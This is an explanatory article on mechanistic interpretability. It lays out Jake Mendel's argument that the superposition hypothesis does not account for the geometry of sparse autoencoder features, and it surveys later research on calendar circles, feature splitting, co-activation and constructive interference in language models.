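# Jake Mendel's argument that the superposition hypothesis does not explain the geometry of sparse autoencoder features

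## How superposition and sparse autoencoders work

On 24 June 2024 Jake Mendel, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He argues that the superposition hypothesis, a leading account of how neural networks store information, does not explain the arrangement of the vectors that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds inside a language model.

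### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in this research, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries. These entries are the coordinates of a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

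A single coordinate of such a space often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one such coordinate, a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they now mostly study directions in the space instead of single coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the model marks a feature as present by adding some amount of its direction to the activation. Some of the best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman",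 is close to the vector for "queen".

### The superposition hypothesis

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly has a use for many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, took up an older suggestion about how a network might fit them in, and showed it happening in small trained networks. Write $x(t)$ for the activation on token $t$, in a space of $d$ dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that

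$$x(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(t)\, v_i , \qquad n \gg d .$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(t)$ is the strength of that feature on the token, which is zero if the feature is absent. The hypothesis adds two conditions. The features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the $f_i(t)$ are zero on any one token. The $v_i$ are also nearly orthogonal, meaning that the cosine similarity of any two of them is close to zero. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

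The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, if we allow a small fixed overlap between them. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), states that the squared cosine similarities of $n$ unit vectors, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors, total at least $n(n-d)/d$. For 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap per pair is therefore at least 0.042. Random directions in the same space have a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.044. By this measure, a random arrangement is almost as good as the best possible one, and the formula does not favour any particular position for a given feature.

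What the overlap costs becomes clear when one tries to read a feature back. The natural readout for feature $i$ is the dot product of the activation with $v_i$:

$$v_i \cdot x(t) = f_i(t) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(t)\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference, which is what other active features contribute because their directions are not quite perpendicular to $v_i$.

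### Three features in a plane

The smallest instructive case has three features and two dimensions. The features are represented by three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is $v_1$ and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0. Feature strengths are never negative, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, corrects both errors. The readouts become 1, 0 and 0, so the two dimensions have represented all three strengths without loss.

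When the first two features are active together, the activation is $v_1 + v_2$, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU returns 0.5, 0.5, 0. The output identifies the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder of any kind could distinguish the two cases.

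Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with an active feature has more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is four in seven, and the scheme fails on most inputs with an active feature.

The same trade-off holds in larger spaces, but interference now comes from many small overlaps instead of a few big ones. In the 512-dimensional space with random directions, if 20 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with $v_i$ have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.2 against a signal of 1. With 500 active features, the error is as large as the signal. Under the superposition hypothesis, interference is therefore noise caused by packing too many directions into the space. Sparsity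 keeps this noise low, and the network can partly filter it out. On this view, the particular value of $v_i \cdot v_j$ carries no information about features $i$ and $j$.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to test whether they would store more features than they had dimensions. Each network used a linear map to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions, and was trained to reconstruct the list using the transpose of the same map, a bias and a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Some overlaps in a pentagon are positive, and a ReLU alone does not remove them. In this case the networks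 learned a slightly negative bias that cut off small positive readouts. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

These were very small networks with features that the experimenters had made up, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear what would carry over to real networks. Superposition is expected to produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular and not in superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as requiring both that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

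### From the hypothesis to the sparse autoencoder

Experimenters know the features of a toy model, but in a trained language model they can observe only the activations and must infer both the directions $v_i$ and the strengths $f_i(t)$ from them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding directions in a cloud of points. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. PCA can return at most $d$ directions, all at right angles, so if a layer holds more than $d$ features, PCA can't give each feature its own direction.

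Working out thousands of unknown strengths from 512 numbers is impossible in general, but it is often possible if the strengths are sparse, meaning that only a handful are nonzero. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades, calling it compressed sensing when the directions are known and dictionary learning when they are not. If the superposition hypothesis is true, interpreting a model becomes a dictionary-learning problem, in which the task is to find a long list of directions such that every activation is a sum of a few of them. In autumn 2023, two groups reported doing this to language models with a sparse autoencoder: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

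An SAE is a separate, small network that takes in the activations of the model under study. It has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ dictionary entries, and the decoder adds up the corresponding vectors to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} \hat f_i(x)\, \hat v_i .$$

The vectors $\hat v_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix. Apart from the constant $c$, the second equation is the superposition formula with learned estimates in place of the unknown features. Researchers therefore call the columns feature vectors, and by "SAE feature geometry" Mendel means the arrangement of these columns.

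Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over a very large number of activations,

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} \hat f_i(x)\, \|\hat v_i\| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strengths. Without this penalty, nothing in training would favor interesting features. Given at least two dictionary entries per dimension, the SAE could copy each coordinate with one entry for positive values and one for negative, which would just reproduce the neurons. The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that includes the factor $\|\hat v_i\|$, the length of the column. This factor prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the strengths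 and lengthening the vectors to compensate. Neither term contains the angle between two columns, so any geometry in the dictionary is a by-product of reconstructing activations sparsely.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because it is weaker. Its encoder, one linear map and a ReLU, resembles a layer of the model itself, whereas a stronger algorithm might find features that the model cannot access.

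The early results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and use it to predict where the feature would be active. By this test, SAE features in Pythia-70M were on average easier to describe than neurons, random directions or principal components, although the advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including one for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was active, and no single neuron matched it. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they accounted for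 at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so 34 million columns are not evidence of 34 million features. In the largest of these dictionaries, roughly 65 per cent of the columns were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Later designs changed how the encoder enforces sparsity. The TopK SAE, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Even with these designs, a low training loss does not show that the columns match the model's own features.

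### Describing where the feature vectors lie

Two SAE features can be compared by their vectors or by their behaviour on data, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. Cosine similarity compares the vectors and needs only the decoder matrix. Co-activation correlation compares behaviour. To compute it, one runs the model over many tokens, records how strongly each feature activates on each token, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two records. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of correlation to match features across two models that differed only in their training seed. The two models' Arabic-script features had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. The angle between those features' vectors would have been meaningless because the vectors are in different activation spaces.

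Within one model both quantities make sense, and they can disagree. Two features might always appear together and still have perpendicular vectors.

Researchers usually plot thousands of feature vectors at once with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours close together. A UMAP plot shows fairly reliably which vectors are close together, but it distorts the distances between far-apart groups. Bricken and colleagues plotted features from dictionaries of several sizes this way and found many tight clusters. Features within a cluster had related meanings and small angles between their vectors.

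Many of the clusters came from feature splitting, in which several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature in a small one. With 512 entries, the dictionary for the one-layer model had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, it had three. One fired mostly on letters within such strings, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 entries, there were many more. Features that prefer different tokens, such as the letter and digit features, will have little or no positive co-activation correlation even when their vectors are close together.

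Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting reveals a family of similar features in the model, packed closely together, which a small dictionary can only represent coarsely, with a single entry. But splitting can also arise when no such family exists. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. An SAE may therefore split a feature because doing so lowers the loss, and researchers cannot tell from splitting alone whether the model contains a family of similar features.

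## The argument that the placement of feature vectors matters

Mendel thought few researchers were trying to explain systematically why SAE features cluster by meaning and split into families. He treats both facts as signs of a gap in the superposition hypothesis, and he did not expect the next generation of SAEs to close it. He was "decently confident" that the idea was on the right lines, and acknowledged that many others, including neuroscientists, had thought something similar before.

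### A test of understanding

Mendel's argument starts from the premise that someone who fully understands an activation space can tell another person everything that matters about it, using only concepts they both understand. Mendel's test is whether the listener can build a functionally equivalent activation space from the description alone, even if its numbers differ from the original's.

He then imagines a believer in SAEs saying that the space contains, for instance, 100 million features, each with a short description in words, and that every activation is a sum of a few of their vectors. The believer would add that any nearly orthogonal placement of the vectors will do. A more careful believer might also specify the correlations between features, though commenters later disputed this addition. The listener can follow this explanation because the features are described in plain language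 and a random set of directions is a simple idea.

Real SAEs fall short of this account. Their reconstructions leave out part of the activation, and it is hard to describe exactly which inputs a feature fires on, let alone predict how strongly it fires. Mendel claims that the account would fail even without these problems, if reconstruction were perfect and every feature had one clear meaning and an accurate description. He argues that a copy with the right features firing on the right inputs, but with their vectors in the wrong places, would contain "a lot less relevant information" and be less usable by a model.

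The interesting version of that last claim is about the angles between feature vectors, in a model that is free to adapt its later layers to the copy. The original model's later layers are trained to use particular directions, so almost any change to the vectors would break them, even a rotation of the whole space that keeps every angle the same. For example, if the vectors for the seven days of the week are nearly orthogonal, the copy still records which day the text mentions, but not that Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday. Later layers would have to store that fact in their own weights. Whether this makes the copy worse depends on whether the model uses the order.

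Under Mendel's rules, sending the listener the decoder matrix does not count as an explanation, even though the matrix gives the position of every feature vector exactly. The listener could rebuild the space from it, but neither party would understand what information the positions hold. If a huge table of unexplained numbers counted as an explanation, so would the original model's weights, which also suffice to reproduce the space. Mendel objects that nobody can yet say in understandable terms what an SAE has captured, though he does not deny that an SAE can capture the geometry.

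### The evidence in the post

Mendel argues that if the feature descriptions contained everything important, a UMAP plot of the feature vectors should be a random mess, but real plots have structure that one can explore for hours. He also takes feature splitting as evidence that a feature's location depends heavily on its meaning and that features may form some complicated hierarchy.

The plots rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the directions are effectively random. Random directions in 512 dimensions almost never lie as close together as the related features in Bricken and colleagues' clusters. But the clusters show only that related features lie near each other, and a defender of the hypothesis could add that as a single extra assumption. Feature splitting is even weaker evidence, since an SAE may split a feature only because doing so lowers its training loss.

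The result on days of the week is harder to explain. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days on a circle in calendar order, and the months likewise. Mendel is interested in the order because high cosine similarity among the seven days, or even a shared plane, would show only that they belong together. Their order is a further fact about the week, and placing similar features near each other does not obviously produce it.

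### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

Engels and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, a larger open one. They reasoned that if a model represents something as a point in a plane, an SAE could cover the plane with two vectors. But both would have to be active every time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should instead learn many vectors in the plane, each for a narrow range of directions, and neighbouring vectors would have high cosine similarity.

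They sorted the GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's features alone, skipping tokens where none of those features was active, and plotted the rebuilt points along their principal components. In one cluster, the points for the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order, in the plane of the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, and the ring widened as it increased, so the shape is closer to a cone. Other clusters gave rings for the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, they found rings for days and months.

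A ring in a plot could be two unrelated one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. Two scores test each cluster for this. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane, which is near zero if some choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. The other is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around any line, which is high if the cluster is a mixture of simpler features that do not occur together. On the two scores combined, the clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

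Engels and colleagues responded by revising the superposition hypothesis to read

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t),$$

where $f_i(t)$ is now a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span a small subspace, nearly orthogonal to the subspaces of all other features. The circle of days becomes a single two-dimensional feature, and its shape is part of the description of that feature. This accommodates Mendel's best example. It does not accommodate the UMAP clusters, because it still requires different features to be nearly orthogonal.

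There is also a complication about what exactly forms the ring. The plotted points are rebuilt activations, which are weighted sums of feature vectors, and it is easy to mistake them for the feature vectors themselves. Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 SAEs, looked at the decoder columns and reported in a comment on the post that they do come out in the right order, but much less obviously. He added that these features tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. That weakens the example a little. If the feature vectors were exactly orthogonal and of length 1, the dot product of the activations on two tokens would be

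$$x(s)\cdot x(t) = \sum_i f_i(s)\, f_i(t),$$

so Monday and Tuesday would stay close together even in the misplaced copy, to the extent that the same features fire on both.

A follow-up post, *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, provides evidence about the vectors alone by comparing decoder vectors across GPT-2 SAEs of several sizes. The smallest SAE, with 768 entries, has one feature for all days of the week. The largest, with 98,304, has ten, of which seven fire on a single day each and three on every day. More surprisingly, in the plane of the two main components of the year features, the angle tracks the date, and features not directly about years also fall in rough historical order. A feature for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump. The order has errors ("medieval" and "fascism" land at about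 the same date), and the plot labels only features to which a person could assign a period. But the order doesn't depend on firing strengths, so it is structure in the placement of the vectors.

### Is the structure everywhere?

Mendel thinks that circles are typical, and that researchers have found few of them because of a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. A circle is easy to plot because it lies in a plane. Researchers were also primed to notice circles because Nanda and colleagues had already shown a small network using them for modular addition, or clock arithmetic. He argues that once we know some structure of this kind exists, it is more natural to assume that it is ubiquitous than to believe in superposition plus an occasional circle. One commenter partly disagreed, arguing that a circle is the natural way to represent addition on a cycle, so circles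 would keep turning up whether or not anyone was looking for them.

Eric Michaud, a co-author of the circle paper, replied that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous", at least with the models, SAEs and method he and his colleagues had used. They had plotted the 500 GPT-2 clusters with the highest average cosine similarity, and he listed twelve that might have interesting structure. One seemed to order numbers by value, another to separate "left" from "right", and another to separate Republicans from Democrats. Of about 2,000 Mistral clusters, only those for days and months looked clearly interesting. He agreed with Mendel that the basic picture of features as independent, nearly orthogonal directions is wrong.

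The count is poor evidence that such structure is rare, because the search could find only shapes that a person would recognise in a two-dimensional plot, which is the limitation Mendel described. Automatic searches can also miss known structure. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* reports that clustering the decoder vectors recovered the single-year features but not the days or the months. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a possible reason for such failures. They trained SAEs on artificial data. When the points lay on a circle, the SAEs kept reducing their loss by placing dozens of vectors around it. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they do in the cone of days, extra vectors soon stopped helping. A search for large groups of neighbouring vectors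 could easily overlook a feature for which the SAE needs only a few.

None of this is positive evidence that the structure is common, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides some. Bhalla and colleagues started from concepts instead of the SAE. They chose concepts whose values vary smoothly or in a cycle, such as age, temperature, colour and day of the week, wrote sentences that differed mainly in that value, and plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The activations formed curved shapes on which nearby points had similar meanings. For example, colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. Bhalla and colleagues call such shapes ubiquitous, and argue that the similarity of feature directions, which Engels and colleagues relied on, may not be enough to find them.

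*CLT features sharpen the cyclical day-of-week manifold* (2026) also reports the ring of days in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, so at least that structure appears in more than one model. But Bhalla and colleagues picked concepts that have a natural scale or cycle, and models also store a lot of information that has neither, such as the names of particular people. For that information, the claim that important structure is everywhere rests mainly on the UMAP plots.

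### Does the model use the circle?

A model might contain a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues tested models on calendar arithmetic with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 prompts about days right and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give (7 and 12). A calendar circle is therefore no evidence that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

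For the two models that could do the task, they changed the position on the circle and watched the answer. They numbered the days and fitted a linear map from the activation on the day's token, reduced to its five main principal components, to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

for day number $\alpha$. To turn Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point into this plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The plane that they had found through the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the raw score for the new answer ended up 2.01 above the score for the old one on average, against 2.58 with the plane fitted for the purpose. At layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a margin of 2.32,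 while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

These experiments are good evidence that the plane encodes which day it is and that later layers read the day from it. They are weaker evidence about the order of the days, because an experimenter could also swap one day for another if the seven points were scattered around the plane in any order. Engels and colleagues also tried other points in the plane and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. That result is equally consistent with a model that rotates around the circle and one that only checks which day is nearest.

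Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The calendar circle is present at the token for the day or month, but it does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

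The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace of the activation from a question about months into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never named a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March but led to different numbers, a difference that would have been lost if the model added directly on a twelve-month circle. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86.

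This is evidence against the model calculating with the calendar circle, but it gives Mendel a better example of geometry that a model computes with. The 28 neurons represent the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers about days and months by moving activations around these number circles, though they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They studied only addition in one model, so the model might still use the calendar circle for other questions, such as how many months separate July from September.

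Two further experiments test whether the positions between the days mean anything, and their results appear to conflict at first. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next in order. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. Distances along the curve also had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's output probabilities.

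Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, steered the same model along the ring at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the ring were seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" push a day's activation towards its neighbours, and had suggested that the gaps between days represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this and reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. In prompts that ask for an hour, steering up to halfway to the next day moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in an early-to-late direction outside the ring moved it by one to two hours.

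Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth result to the choice of layer. Near the output, changing the activation changes the answer almost directly, whereas a change at layer 2 passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it. On the prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues used, steering at layer 2 again gave steps. However, the result may not extend to colours or temperatures, because days are discrete. Part of the stepped pattern also comes from the model's scores for the names of the days.

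These findings are compatible if the circle mainly records which day it is. The early layers put the days at seven points on a ring, the model does its arithmetic with ordinary numbers, and a ring forms again near the output, where most of the probability not given to the model's answer goes to the days next to it. On that reading, Mendel's third premise holds better for some features than for others. If the early vectors for the days pointed elsewhere, the model could probably still do the sums, as long as it could tell the days apart. Scrambling the number circles would probably do much more damage. None of these researchers built the misplaced copy Mendel imagined, so nobody has measured the loss in either case. It is also unclear why the early layers would put the days in calendar order if the arithmetic does not depend on it.

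## Whether correlations between features explain their placement

The calendar order may come from the training text. Writers mention January with February more often than with August, and a model might arrange its vectors to match. Mendel allowed for such an explanation by letting his imagined believer "specify the correlations between features" and treat all other details of the placement as random. Adam Scherlis, who had co-written a theoretical paper on polysemantic neurons, thought this allowed the believer too much. In a later LessWrong review, he wrote that the post "holds up pretty well" but objected that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves and contains all the interesting parts.

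### Two meanings of "correlation"

Scherlis is clearly right if "correlation" means cosine similarity. Let the feature vectors be the columns of a matrix $V$, so that $V^\top V$ is the table of all their dot products. If another dictionary $V'$ has the same table, then $V' = QV$ for some rotation $Q$, possibly combined with a reflection. A later layer that reads $V$ through weights $A$ can read $V'$ through $AQ^\top$, because $AQ^\top QV = AV$. The two dictionaries are therefore interchangeable for a model that is free to adapt its later layers. A believer who lists every cosine similarity is stating the geometry itself, as he would be if he sent the decoder matrix.

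Co-activation correlations are facts about the data and need not match the angles between features. The claim that they determine the geometry is therefore a real explanation, which could be false. Mendel's sentence makes more sense if he means these correlations, since a full table of cosine similarities would leave only the rotation to be random.

### The shuffled week

How much the superposition hypothesis leaves unexplained depends on the version of the hypothesis. In the simplest version, any nearly orthogonal placement of features will do. The commenter who thought circles were the natural way to represent cyclic addition proposed a weaker version, in which the total interference on each feature matters, but not which features cause it or how much each contributes. In an even weaker version, a feature's position depends on which other features tend to be active with it.

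Total interference alone doesn't explain why the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as Engels and colleagues found. If seven unit vectors are equally spaced around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its two nearest neighbours, −0.22 with the next two and −0.90 with the two farthest away. The squares of these six numbers add up to 2.5. Shuffling the labels, so that Monday sits between Thursday and Saturday, breaks the calendar order but leaves each day's total at 2.5. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, if rotations and reflections count as the same, and all have the same total interference, though only one is the calendar order. This example supports the commenter's view that the version of the hypothesis that counts only total interference is "pretty well falsified".

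Co-activation can still explain where features are placed, provided that the data contain the order. This explanation was part of the superposition picture from early on. In their 2022 toy models, Elhage and colleagues included pairs of features that were always active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network made the members of each pair perpendicular. With three pairs there was no room for this, and the six vectors formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When the features were less sparse, each pair collapsed onto a single direction halfway between them. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

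So correlated features were perpendicular in these networks when there was enough room, and close together only when there wasn't. If the same holds in language models, semantic clusters suggest that the model lacks the room to keep related features perpendicular.

### Features that occur together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence from a real SAE. They ran Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents and used an SAE with about 16,000 features from the middle of the model to count how often each pair of features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then sorted the features into groups using only these counts, not the features' vectors. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific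 papers.

These groups also occupied different regions of activation space. They matched groups based on cosine similarity better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its vector, beating the same classifier on random vectors by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but they do not measure how much of the geometry co-occurrence explains. The groups are very coarse, so knowing that a feature belongs with the code features does little to locate it among them. When Li and colleagues searched SAE vectors for finer patterns, such as the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", they at first found mostly noise.

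The choice of a 256-token block also matters. A feature for Monday will rarely be active on the same token as a feature for Tuesday or Thursday, so counting token by token gives no obvious reason for calendar order. The order is more likely to show up over a longer stretch of text. That may be why Michaud and his co-authors on the circle paper found nothing interesting when they grouped features by how often they fire together, though his comment on Mendel's post does not specify the unit they counted over.

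### When interference helps

Since related features could lie close together and also occur together simply because they have related meanings, Li and colleagues' result does not show that one causes the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built a setting in which the features are known and the correlations come from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each training example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and consists of 10,000 ones and zeros that record which words appear in them. As in the toy models of 2022, a network has to compress this list into $m$ dimensions and rebuild it. Its output for word $i$ is

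$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the word's vector and $b_i$ its bias.

In the standard picture, $w_i$ has a length of about 1 and the sum is only noise. But suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a vector of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. When both are present, each word's own term contributes ½ and the other word adds the remaining ½. This interference, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference, makes the reconstruction perfect.

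The same thing can happen with many words at once. Without the ReLU, the best network of this kind projects the data onto its $m$ leading principal components. If the data vary in only $m$ directions, the interference on word $i$ (after subtracting averages) is exactly $(1-\|w_i\|^2) f_i$, the part of the answer that the word's own term leaves out. The squared lengths of all the vectors in this solution add up to $m$, whereas they would add up to the number of words if every vector had length 1. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and 10,000. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favors constructive interference, and so does a small $m$.

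Real text varies in more than $m$ directions, so the trained networks combined the two methods. For example, given only the word "Christmas", one network returned a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words improved the reconstruction, and "December" was among those that helped most. When similar words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

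The network's vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the principal components of the raw word data formed the same circle before any network was trained. Seasonal words such as "summer" lined up with their months. In a second text collection, the days of the week also formed a circle.

These arrangements depended on how many dimensions the network had. At 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters for verbs, names, sports and so on. At 800, the clusters were weaker, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular and lost their order, while the Roman numerals stayed in sequence. Elhage and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their small networks. So neither the data nor the number of features is enough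 to predict the geometry.

A word's position could also be informative when the network reconstructed the word poorly. Such words still fell into sensible clusters, apparently because the network had learned which other words they go with before it could tell them apart. This is close to what Mendel meant by claiming that position carries information of its own.

It is less certain that language models use the same mechanism. Constructive interference requires the helping features to be present in the same activation. This happens automatically when one vector has to hold every word in a passage, as in this setting, but a language model has a separate activation for each token and is trained to predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but they had trained it to list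 all the words that had appeared so far, which again rewards holding many words at once.

### Circles without correlations

Prieto and colleagues also showed that co-activation cannot fully explain where features are placed. They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, and another to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The number vectors still contained circles, and the city vectors contained a map of the United States. A linear readout of the city vectors could locate cities it had not been fitted on.

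Their explanation is that these networks represent values. A presence-coding feature marks whether something, such as the word "cat", is there. A value-coding feature represents a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. If a network needs both the sine and cosine of an angle and represents them linearly, a plot of the two will show a circle, whether or not the inputs ever occur together.

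To test whether the networks relied on these values, they removed parts of the vectors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9 | 100 |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4 | 3.1 |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, but the networks needed little else. This kind of geometry exists because the computation requires it. The number circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, which the model uses for addition, seem to be an example, whereas the circle of months could come from the text alone. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds by checking whether a shape matches the co-activation pattern, but they did not try this on a large language model. It may be difficult, because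 a quantity that a model computes with can also be reflected in which words occur together.

### From six numbers to a circle

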